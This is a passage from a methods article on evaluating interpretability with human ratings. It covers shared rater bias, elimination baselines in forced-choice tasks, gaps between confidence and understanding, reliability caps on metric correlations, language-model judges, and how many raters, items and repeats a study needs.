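The ranking of the features is still correct if b is the same for every feature, but it becomes less accurate if b varies. In the invented Panels A and B, the differences between features had a variance of 0.30. Suppose 0.20 of this comes from the quality the researchers want to measure and 0.10 from the attractiveness of the images, and that the two are unrelated. The average of twenty raters still has a reliability of 0.87, so a new panel would produce a similar ranking. However, the variance of that average is 0.345, so its correlation with the intended quality is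 only √(0.20/0.345) = 0.76. An unlimited number of raters would raise this only to √(0.20/0.30) = 0.82.

Shared bias can also distort comparisons between models. If the bias b averages 0.5 points for one model's features and 0.2 for another's, the first model will appear 0.3 points better even if people understand both sets of features equally well.

### Correct choices without useful examples

A forced-choice task has a correct answer, but people can sometimes find it without understanding the feature. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine models using Borowski and colleagues' task, in which participants see both strongly and weakly activating images before they choose. It found no sign that larger models or larger training datasets made units easier to understand.

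Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that participants could solve some trials by elimination. In one trial, the weakly activating images made it clear that the unit does not detect corn, so participants could choose correctly even though it was hard to say what the unit does detect.

To measure the effect, they ran a control experiment with two of the nine models. They replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of each unit's range (ranked 25,000th out of 50,000), which carry little or no information about what the unit responds to. They left the weakly activating images in place. If the task measured only understanding, participants should have been right about 50% of the time.

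For ResNet-50, 62 participants were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, 46 participants were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials (51.3% to 55.9%). More participants would have narrowed these intervals without moving them towards 50%. Repeated items would not have revealed the problem either, because someone who rules out corn once will probably do so again. Borowski and colleagues' condition without examples could not have revealed it, because that condition also removed the weakly activating images.

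The table compares these baselines with the original scores for the two models.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with informative images | 83% | 80% |
| Correct with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Share of trials understood, after correcting for elimination | 57.5% | 56.9% |

ResNet-50 had the higher original score, but subtracting the baselines puts ViT-B/32 ahead, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. They report no statistical test of the reversal. Uncertainty in the two baselines alone gives the 3.4-point gap a standard error of about 1.5 points, and uncertainty in the original scores would increase it.

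The reversal also depends on how we correct for the baseline. Suppose participants understand the unit in a share u of trials and always get these right, and are right at the baseline rate g in the rest. Their accuracy is then p = u + (1 − u)g, which gives

u = (p − g) / (1 − g)

This is the usual correction for guessing, and it puts the two models almost level (last row of the table). The control experiment is therefore good evidence that ResNet-50's original three-point lead doesn't show it is easier to understand, but weak evidence that ViT-B/32 is easier.

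### Confidence without understanding

For their main study, Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants could not answer by ruling out a wrong option. In one, participants clicked where they expected a feature to appear in a new image. In the other, they described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered six models and 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

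Features from DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, drew the highest average confidence, 3.68, compared with 3.38 to 3.61 for the other models. Yet DINOv2 had the lowest score on the clicking task, 71, where chance is 50. ViT-B, a model of similar size trained on labelled images, scored 86. People's descriptions of DINOv2 features also agreed with one another least and had the second-lowest match with the features' images, as measured by a separate model that compares text with pictures.

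DINOv2 ranked first for confidence, but its lead of 0.07 over ViT-B could be chance. Each model received about 900 descriptions, so if confidence ratings have a standard deviation of about 1 point, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.05. Even so, people were about equally confident about the two models and much worse at locating DINOv2's features, so confidence was still a poor guide to understanding. DINOv2's low clicking score doesn't depend much on how the researchers determined where a feature appears. When they scored the same clicks with a second method, DINOv2 rose only from sixth place to fifth.

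### Ratings compared with what people can do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran an early test of whether ratings reflect understanding. They recruited 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 responses. The students predicted the outputs of models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or people's incomes as above or below $50,000. They made predictions before and after seeing explanations from one of five methods.

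In one version of the test, the students saw an input and the model's prediction, then predicted its output for an edited copy of the input. On the second round they also saw an explanation of the original prediction and rated from 1 to 7 whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". If the ratings reflected how useful the explanations were, students should have predicted more accurately after explanations they rated highly.

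Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with higher accuracy. A one-point increase in rating, from 4 to 5, was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and 5.3 for incomes. These intervals include zero, but they also include increases large enough to matter. If each extra point on the scale added 5 percentage points, accuracy would be about 20 points higher at a rating of 6 than at a rating of 2. Hase and Bansal note that they have not ruled out an association.

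Ratings also matched gains in accuracy for some methods but not others. A combination of several explanations received some of the highest ratings but produced no clear improvement in accuracy. LIME, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction, had both the highest rating for the income data (5.36) and the clearest gain in accuracy there (11 percentage points), so a researcher who relied on ratings would have chosen the right method in that case.

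Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether people can tell a useful explanation from an empty one. They asked 189 people in the United States to choose the age at which imaginary people should start claiming a public pension to receive the most money. Participants practised on ten cases, seeing the best answer after each, and then took a test with ten more. One group of 63 received no explanations during practice. Another received "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but add no information, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The third group received useful explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments.

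| Explanations during practice | Average test error in years |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.05 |
| Useful | 2.52 |

The group given useful explanations made smaller errors than the group given empty ones (p = 0.0025), but its advantage over the group given none was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Yet satisfaction with the AI agent was equivalent in the two groups that received explanations, meaning that the researchers could just barely rule out a difference of more than half a point on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048).

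The wording of the statements makes this result less surprising. Two of the three satisfaction statements were about enjoying the agent or working with it, and people can enjoy an agent that teaches them nothing. Another set was about whether the explanations helped participants understand the cases, which is closer to a rating of interpretability. For that set, Shymanski and colleagues could not show either that the groups differed or that they were equivalent.

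Two of the study's three ratings correlated with performance. People who made smaller errors gave higher ratings to the practice section (r = −0.39) and to the helpfulness of the explanations (r = −0.32). But participants saw their errors during the test, before they gave any ratings. Someone who had just done well may have credited the explanations, whether or not the explanations had helped.

### Explanations that are partly wrong

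In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how accurate an explanation was and measured both performance and ratings. The 200 participants each saw wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would put each one in Class A or Class B. The researchers simulated the AI, so they knew its rule exactly. A line belonged to Class A if a certain stretch contained a peak, and to Class B if that stretch contained a valley. Other peaks and valleys of similar size made the right stretch hard to find without help.

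A coloured highlight showed participants where to look. For one group, it covered the right stretch exactly. For the other three groups, the researchers moved it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right stretch. The highlights otherwise looked the same. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the correct pattern |
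|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

In the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, and nobody was right more than 75% of the time. Even so, 40% and 37% of these groups agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of the group with correct highlights. About 20 of the 50 people in the 70% group said they understood, but only four of the 50 could name the pattern.

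The ratings fell as the explanations got worse, so they were of some use for comparing groups. They were less useful for telling which individuals had understood. Among participants shown correct highlights, the five ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, most of the correlations were near zero.

We should expect low correlations for the two groups with the worst highlights. Guessing on 20 trials produces a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so most of the variation in their accuracy was luck, which no rating could predict. The 85% group is stronger evidence, because its members differed more in how well they had learned the task. But a correlation based on 51 people has a standard error of about 0.14, so Baer and colleagues could have missed a modest relationship in this group.

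### Surface properties of highlighted text

People can misread even a simple visual explanation in a predictable way. Some methods explain a language model's decision by shading each word of the input, with a stronger colour for words that influenced the decision more. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people read the shading as intended. They collected 7,500 ratings by showing 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews and asking them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model.

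The researchers assigned the shading at random, separately for each participant. Long words were therefore no more likely than short ones to have a strong colour, and any effect of length on the ratings had to come from the reader. They fitted a mixed model, which separated differences between participants from shared effects.

Shading had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people largely understood the explanation. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. The initial rise may occur because a longer word fills a larger coloured box. People also gave higher ratings to words in shorter sentences and to words with strong positive or negative meanings. The effect of strong meanings suggests that people partly answered a different question, namely how important the word seemed to them.

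Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers, and then with 60 people who saw shading from a real explanation method instead of random shading. Word length affected ratings in all three studies. Sentence length had a clear effect in only the first two. The German study did not test the effect of sentiment, and the effect found in the first study did not recur in the third.

Neighbouring words also affect how important a shaded word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues ran a similar study with 100 participants and sentences from Wikipedia (*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, 2023). They confirmed the effect of word length and found that, with random shading, a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important. An unrelated neighbour made the word beside it seem less important by contrast. The pattern differed somewhat when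 the shading came from a real explanation method.

These effects could mislead a researcher who compares explanation methods by asking people which words mattered. If one method tends to highlight long words and another short ones, people will misread the two in different ways, and new raters will make the same errors. Schuff and colleagues report that switching to bar charts removed the influence of word length, and that adjusting the colours reduced the tendency for ratings to rise over the session.

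### When ratings are the right measure

Ratings can still be valid when researchers want to know how people experience an explanation, for example whether they find it pleasant, clear or worth reading. If people find the empty pension explanations as satisfying as the useful ones, ratings that show this are correct. Satisfaction and the ability to predict a model need different measures, a rating for the first and a prediction task for the second.

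Whether an effect counts as bias therefore depends on the conclusion drawn from the ratings. If raters give an extra half-point to a feature with attractive images, that is an error when the score is meant to measure how well they understand the feature, but not when it is meant to measure how much they like the display. A researcher with only ratings can conclude that people find one method's explanations clearer, but needs other evidence to conclude that people understand the model better.

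Performance tests have a similar limit. Shymanski and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues, who argue that neither ratings nor tests of understanding are good predictors of how well people and an AI perform together. If an explanation is meant to help doctors make better diagnoses with an AI's assistance, the researcher should measure how good the diagnoses are.

Experts may also give more informative ratings. Shymanski and colleagues cite evidence for this, and their own participants were almost all new to the task. But experts can share a bias too, especially if they have the same training, so their ratings need the same checks.

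### Checks that can expose shared bias

An uninformative control removes the useful part of an item and leaves everything else unchanged. Colin and colleagues did this for a forced-choice task by swapping one set of images. For ratings, a researcher could include randomly chosen sets of images and present them as if they belonged to a feature. If real features average 3.8 and random sets average 3.1, raters are giving images with no common pattern most of the score they give real features.

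Each model or explanation method needs its own control, because baselines can differ, as they did for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. Subtracting the baseline requires caution, since raters' bias may differ between real features and random images. The control shows that part of the score doesn't depend on understanding, but not exactly how large that part is for each item.

Prediction tasks test whether people who say they understand can use that understanding. The test items must be new, and people must not be able to succeed without understanding. Hase and Bansal ensured the model was wrong on half of the inputs, so someone who always gave the true answer would match the model only 50% of the time. Asking people to describe the pattern provides a further check. In the group that Baer and colleagues showed correct highlights, 23 participants predicted at least 80% of the test items correctly, but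 nine of them named the wrong pattern.

Researchers can also plant explanations they know are wrong. Baer and colleagues describe earlier experiments of this kind, including one by Morrison and colleagues in which people identified birds with help from an AI. Wrong explanations made participants less accurate, particularly non-experts. However, the experiment measured people's performance with the AI's help, so the explanations may have changed how much people relied on the AI rather than how well they understood it.

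A planted error has to be plausible. If the example images show wheels and the description says "birds", every attentive rater will notice, and the item is only a catch trial. The neuron that responds to grass near animals is a better test. "Grass" fits all of its example images, but the researcher can confirm that the description is wrong by showing the network an empty lawn. Researchers rarely have a complete and correct explanation of a real network, but they can often show that a particular description is false.

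Using several of these checks together can show what raters respond to. Suppose people rate how well descriptions explain a set of features, and correct descriptions average 4.1, plausible but wrong ones 3.9, and empty ones such as "certain visual patterns" 2.4. The raters notice when a description contains no information, but they hardly distinguish correct descriptions from plausible wrong ones. An average of 4.1 for a new explanation method would then show that its descriptions are specific and plausible, but a prediction task would be needed to test whether they are correct.

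## What a study can conclude and how many raters, items and repeats it needs

Besides checks for shared bias, a study needs enough ratings to support its claim. Interpretability studies make four main kinds of claim: that one method is more interpretable than another on average, that a particular feature is interpretable, that a particular person finds it interpretable, and that an automatic score matches human judgement. The number of ratings needed depends on the kind of claim, so 600 can be plenty for one and far too few for another.

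### One method is more interpretable on average

Individual ratings can be quite unreliable here, because only the average over many features matters. Suppose N features get K ratings each, and every rating comes from a different person. The variance of the method's mean is

σ²(item)/N + σ²(E)/(N × K)

The left term comes from which features the study happens to include, and the right term comes from all the variation the raters add. In Panel A, the invented panel with large lasting differences between raters, σ²(item) is 0.30 and σ²(E) is 0.90. The table shows four ways to divide 600 ratings.

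| Design | Variance from choice of features | Variance from raters | Variance of the method's mean | Reliability of each feature's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 features, 1 rating each | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.0020 | 0.25 |
| 200 features, 3 ratings each | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0030 | 0.50 |
| 60 features, 10 ratings each | 0.0050 | 0.0015 | 0.0065 | 0.77 |
| 50 features, 12 ratings each | 0.0060 | 0.0015 | 0.0075 | 0.80 |

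Spreading a fixed number of ratings over the most features gives the most precise mean for a method, although it gives the least reliable score for each feature. Suppose two methods each get 600 ratings on their own features. The 95% margin on the difference between their means is about ±0.12 points with 600 features per method, each rated once, and ±0.22 points with 60 features, each rated ten times. An advantage of 0.2 points would therefore be clearly detectable only with 600 features. The two designs differ less in precision if both methods explain the same features, because features that are easy under both methods no longer affect the difference.

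Few studies can recruit 600 people. If 50 people rate 12 features each, differences in strictness among them add 0.20/50 = 0.004 to the variance, bringing the total to 0.0057 with 600 features and 0.0102 with 60. Having the same people score both methods keeps this extra variance out of the comparison.

### Colin and colleagues' pilot

Before their main experiment, Colin and colleagues had to choose between testing more features and running more trials per feature. In a pilot, they collected judgements of 80 neurons from DINOv2, which gave an overall score of 0.5555. They then simulated smaller studies by resampling the data 200 times for each design.

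| Simulated design | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|
| 10 neurons, all their trials | 0.0291 |
| 30 neurons, all their trials | 0.0142 |
| 60 neurons, all their trials | 0.0057 |
| 80 neurons, 1 image, 1 trial | 0.0376 |
| 80 neurons, 1 image, 3 trials | 0.0278 |
| 80 neurons, 10 images, 1 trial | 0.0083 |

One study concluded that the number of features matters more than the number of trials per feature. This is right for estimating a model's average score, but the study's simulations don't show it. The score from all 80 neurons with three trials each varied more than the score from 30 neurons with all their trials. The designs also used different numbers of responses, so they don't show how best to divide a fixed number of responses between features and trials.

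The simulations only measure how close each design comes to the score for the same 80 neurons. A sample of 60 is bound to come close, because it leaves out only 20. The results for 10, 30 and 60 neurons are roughly what we would expect if neurons' scores had a standard deviation of 0.1. In that case, an estimate of the average of a much larger population from 60 neurons would have a standard error of about 0.013, more than twice the 0.0057 in the table.

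Colin and colleagues also give a better argument, which matches the variance formula. The 80 neurons stand in for a much larger population, and extra trials on the same neurons can't make them more representative. The main experiment therefore spread 1,677 clicking trials per model over 545 to 1,305 features. With only one to three trials per feature on average, the experiment can compare models but provides little evidence about any single feature.

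Research on other kinds of ratings gives mixed evidence on whether to use more items or collect more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once each gave more stable results than rating half as many twice each. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make comparisons between two AI models more reproducible.

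The choice of statistic may explain part of the difference. If a researcher measures how far an automatic score is from the average human rating of each item, noise in the human averages tends to increase this distance. Adding ratings per item removes the increase, but adding items doesn't. The best number of ratings per item also depends on raters' habits. It rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another when the simulations in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took account of how the same rater behaves across items.

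### A particular feature is interpretable

A claim about one feature needs a reliable average for that feature. Solving the Spearman-Brown formula for the number of raters gives

n = R(1 − r) / [r(1 − R)]

where r is the reliability of one rating and R is the reliability the researcher wants. With r = 0.25, as in Panel A, a reliability of 0.8 takes 12 raters, so 600 ratings cover 50 features. A reliability of 0.9 takes 27 raters, and the budget covers only 22 features.

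If the claim is that a feature scores above a cut-off, the standard error matters more than the reliability. With 12 raters, the standard error is √(0.90/12) = 0.27 points, so a feature with an average of 4.3 has a 95% interval of about 3.8 to 4.8, and the researcher can't be confident that raters in general would give it at least 4. Narrowing the interval to ±0.25 points would require 56 raters.

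A researcher who rates 50 features and then presents the highest-rated one has selected partly for lucky ratings. At a reliability of 0.8, a feature that scores one point above the overall average should score only about 0.8 points above it when a new panel rates it.

### A particular person finds it interpretable

For a claim about one person, other people's ratings are no substitute for repeats. The person's lasting opinion of the feature is now what the researcher wants to measure, so only momentary noise counts as error. If one person rates each feature on m occasions, the reliability of their averages in Panel A is

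(0.30 + 0.30) / (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.40/m)

This is 0.60 for one rating, 0.75 for two and 0.82 for three. In the noisier Panel B, reaching 0.8 takes eight ratings. A rater would recognise a feature shown eight times, so a study of such a panel should avoid claims about individual raters.

Estimating the self-consistency of the whole group takes far fewer repeated ratings. Sixty repeats spread over many raters are enough for a rough estimate. If these are taken from the total of 600 ratings, the study can still cover 540 different features, and the variance of the method's mean rises only from 0.0020 to 0.0022.

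### An automatic score matches human judgement

A good automatic score would make most human ratings unnecessary. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* published more than 130,000 human responses to help develop one. It found no meaningful relation between how easy a unit was to interpret and how rarely it activated. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning* (2021) likewise concluded that metrics computed without people did not represent what matters for human interpretability. But noise in human ratings lowers their correlation with even a good score.

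To see by how much, let H be the average human rating of an item, T the part that a very large panel would agree on, and e the remaining error, so that H = T + e. Let S be the automatic score. If e is unrelated to S, the covariance of S with H is the same as its covariance with T, but H varies more than T does. Therefore

correlation(S, H) = correlation(S, T) × σ(T)/σ(H) = correlation(S, T) × √R

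where R is the reliability of the average ratings. A perfect score has a correlation of 1 with T, so its expected correlation with the ratings is √R. In Chouman and colleagues' study of answers about a VAE, the average of nine ratings had a reliability of 0.377, which puts the cap at √0.377 = 0.61. With single ratings as unreliable as theirs (0.066), it would take 61 raters per answer to raise the cap to 0.9.

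The averages of two separate panels of nine people would correlate less closely with each other. *SCRIBE* (2026) explains that their expected correlation equals the reliability, which is only 0.377 here.

Researchers sometimes treat reliability itself as the highest correlation an ideal model could reach. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) does this with the ICC of the average rating. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) calls this a common misinterpretation, because reliability limits the share of variance explained (R²), not the correlation. At a reliability of 0.377, for example, an automatic score with a correlation of 0.5 would wrongly seem to exceed the maximum.

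If the automatic score is also noisy, the cap falls to the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) estimated a model's reliability from the average correlation between ten variants of it scoring the same 137 images. If the model's reliability were 0.7 and the human reliability 0.377, the cap would be 0.51.

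### Automatic metrics for counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to an input that would change a model's decision, such as a different odour that would make the model classify a mushroom as edible. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven automatic metrics with human ratings of 85 such explanations. Each of the 167 participants used a four-point scale to rate 12 explanations on five questions, such as whether the explanation was plausible. Each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings, which the researchers averaged into one quality score.

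The best metric was the trust score, which measures how much closer the altered case lies to examples of its predicted class than to those of any other class. Its correlation with the quality score was 0.307 across all 85 explanations, and the other six metrics had correlations below 0.1 in absolute value. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that current metrics are not reliable proxies for human judgement.

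To tell how much of this is due to noisy ratings, we need the reliability of the average scores, which the paper calls "modest" without giving the ICC. It does report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88, but this measures how consistent the five questions are with each other, not how consistent the raters are. We can roughly estimate the reliability from the 85 average scores, which had a standard deviation of 0.22 points. The table uses two assumed values for how far one person's score typically is from the explanation's average.

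| Typical distance of one person's score from the average | Reliability of the average | Cap | Trust score correlation divided by the cap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.12 to 0.59 |
| 0.8 points | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.74 |

Noisy ratings can't explain why six of the metrics did so badly overall, because their corrected correlations stay below about 0.15 even with the lower cap. The conclusion about the trust score is less certain. If the ratings were as noisy as in the bottom row, the trust score could be a fairly good measure, with the study too small to detect it.

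The cap also affects the power analysis. Liedeker and colleagues calculate that the 25 to 30 explanations in each of their three datasets gave an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.50 or more. That is the correlation with the noisy averages, so with a cap of 0.66, a metric's correlation with what people really think would have to be about 0.75 to give the same chance.

Their finding that the datasets differ is harder to attribute to noise. For the mushroom data, people preferred explanations that changed fewer features, and several metrics correlated negatively with the ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For the obesity data, the clear correlations were positive (0.37 to 0.52). One metric, which measures how unrelated the changed features are, had a negative correlation for mushrooms and a positive one for obesity. Unreliable ratings pull correlations towards zero but don't systematically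 reverse them. Opposite relationships like these can cancel when the datasets are combined, which is another reason the overall correlations are weak.

### When correcting for the cap misleads

Dividing a correlation by the cap estimates what the correlation would be with a very large panel. If the reliability estimate is too low, the result will be too high, and can even be above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. For example, an observed correlation of 0.45 and an estimated reliability of 0.16, which gives a cap of 0.40, produce a corrected correlation of 0.45/0.40 = 1.13. The interval for the corrected correlation should therefore include the uncertainty in the reliability, which the intervals in the table above leave out.

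The reliability coefficient must also fit the study's design. The 0.377 comes from an ICC for absolute agreement, which counts differences in raters' strictness as error. When the same nine people rate every answer, those differences shift every answer's average equally and don't affect the correlation, so the true cap is somewhat above 0.61.

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) has the opposite problem. The group of three raters changed from one excerpt to the next, but the paper uses a version of the ICC that ignores differences in how strict raters are. Its values of 0.49 to 0.55 for a single rating imply a cap of 0.86 to 0.88 for the average of three. The true cap is probably lower, because an excerpt that happened to get strict raters would have a lower average.

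Correcting the correlation for rater noise also assumes that the automatic score is unrelated to the raters' errors. A score trained on the same ratings can fit their noise, which can push its correlation with them above the cap, so researchers should test it on new ratings. A shared bias causes a different problem because it is part of the true score T. If attractive images get both higher ratings and higher automatic scores, the corrected correlation could be close to 1 even if neither measures understanding.

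A researcher who only wants to know which of two automatic scores correlates better with human ratings can skip the correction for unreliable ratings if both scores are compared with the same ratings. The correction divides both correlations by the same number, so it doesn't change which is higher.

### Language models as judges

Language models can rate explanations in place of people, but their answers may change from run to run. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) gave three openly available models the same judging tasks three times with identical instructions. In one task, the model decided whether a summary was consistent with its source. In another, it chose the better of two chatbot conversations or called a tie. The table shows each model's agreement with itself across runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and its accuracy on the summaries, where 50% is chance.

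| | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha across runs, summaries | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Alpha across runs, conversations | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy of a single run | 59.1% | 69.8% | 79.4% |
| Accuracy of the majority of three runs | 61.4% | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| Majority accuracy if errors were independent | 63.5% | 78.1% | 89.0% |
| Accuracy with random sampling off | 58.4% | 69.3% | 79.2% |

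The majority vote helped each model, but much less than it would have if every run had the same independent chance of an error on every summary. Qwen3 gained 1.2 percentage points instead of 9.6, so it must have made most of its mistakes on the same summaries each time. Repeated runs of one model share its lasting errors, as do repeated answers from one person.

Turning off random sampling makes a model judge repeat its output exactly. When Haldar and Hockenmaier did this, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the typical variation between runs. They conclude that it hurts performance, but it is safer to conclude only that perfect self-consistency did not make the judges more accurate.

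Checking one model's judgements against another's is also weak evidence if the two models are closely related. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way to train sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's activity into separate features. The study used GPT-5-mini to judge whether written descriptions of the features predicted when they would activate. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched those of three human annotators 97.3% of the time, and its scores correlated with theirs at 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86.

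When Jin and colleagues repeated the judging with GPT-5, its scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94, and both models ranked the five training methods in the same order. But two models from one developer may share training data and tendencies, so they can make the same mistakes. Two judges can also agree on a difference that comes from chance in training. With GPT-5-mini as judge, the new method scored 0.003 higher than ordinary Batch TopK training, but the lead disappeared when the researchers averaged five training runs of each method (0.9309 against 0.9311).

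### Dropping or down-weighting inconsistent raters

Giving inconsistent raters less influence seems an obvious way to reduce noise. The EffiARA framework does this with a score for each rater:

score = λ × agreement with self + (1 − λ) × average agreement with others

The researcher chooses λ between 0 and 1, and the framework rescales the scores to average 1. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection* (Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2024) introduced the framework in a study where six students labelled social media posts about the war in Ukraine as repeating a known false claim, debunking it or doing neither. The plan devoted 720 of the 3,600 labels to repeats two weeks later. With λ = 0.5, the scores ranged from 0.94 to 1.11, so the most reliable student's labels counted only 18% more than the least reliable student's.

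Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* that using these scores to train a classifier raised its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, from 0.691 to 0.740. That is a large gain for such similar weights, and it may be partly luck, because the F1 score counts the three labels equally and only 29 of the 556 test posts were debunks. The test also used only posts on which two students had agreed, so it can't show whether the weights help on disputed ones.

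The same paper describes a project on Chinese news in which replacing one unreliable annotator raised average agreement between annotators from 0.396 to 0.465. Agreement is likely to rise whenever a project removes the person who disagrees most, even if that person was right. In Panel A, a rule that removes raters who disagree with the others could remove the birdwatchers, even though their opinions about wading birds are stable and informed.

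Weighting by self-consistency alone (λ = 1) would keep the birdwatchers, but it improves the average very little. Suppose half of a panel of twenty has a momentary variance of 0.20 and the other half 0.60, so that the average is 0.40, as in Panel A. With equal weights, the error variance of a feature's average rating is 0.045. Dropping the ten noisier raters raises it to 0.070, because the lasting differences between raters then average out over only ten people. Ideal weights lower it from 0.045 to only 0.043. In practice, the researcher would have to estimate the weights from a few repeats per rater, which would reduce the gain further.

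Dropping inconsistent raters can also change what the average means. Suppose 60% of raters understand a feature and always give it a 4, while the others are confused and give it a 1 or a 3 with equal probability. The average is 3.2, but it rises to 4.0 if the researcher removes everyone whose ratings vary. The researcher has then removed the people whose ratings showed that the feature is confusing. A consistency rule also favours people who remember their answers or always press the same key.

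*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) defends keeping noisy ratings for a similar reason. Agreement between its raters was low, with weighted kappas of 0.30 to 0.42, but it argues that human assessment of explanations consists of subjective ratings. That is a good reason to keep the raters, although noise still lowers the maximum correlation their ratings can have with any other measure.

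It is safer to exclude people only for failing checks set in advance, such as catch trials, but even these can select for ability. Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people and analysed 377, all of whom had passed the attention checks and at least four of six practice trials. The scores therefore describe people who could learn the task, and an unselected group might do worse on every model.

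### Figures to report

A single reliability figure can be misleading. In *Visual explanations for polyp detection* (2022), a study of doctors' opinions, the ICC for the average rating was 0.794, which the paper calls fair. Fleiss' kappa for the same ratings was only 0.049, so individual doctors agreed barely more often than chance would predict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, measures consistency of interpretation with a kappa between different people, which doesn't measure whether each person's judgements are consistent with their own earlier ones.

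A study that relies on human ratings should report:

- **Design:** the number of raters, items and ratings per item, and whether the same people rated everything.
- **Averages:** each method's mean and the difference between methods, with standard errors that allow for the choice of both raters and items.
- **Reliability:** the ICC for one rating and for the average the study uses, with the version and 95% intervals. If there are enough repeats, the item, rater, rater-by-item and momentary variances are more useful still.
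- **Self-consistency:** the number of repeats, the gap between them, any feedback, the percentage of identical answers with the level expected by chance, and the within-rater standard deviation for ratings on a scale.
- **Automatic scores:** the observed correlation, the number of items, the cap, and the corrected correlation with its interval.
- **Language model judges:** the exact model, instructions and sampling settings, the number of runs, and agreement across runs and with people.
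- **Exclusions:** the rule, when the researchers chose it, how many people it removed, and the results with everyone included.

Researchers should also publish every rating with an anonymous code for the rater, a code for the item and the time of the answer. Others could then calculate figures that a paper omits, such as the ICC for the counterfactual explanations.
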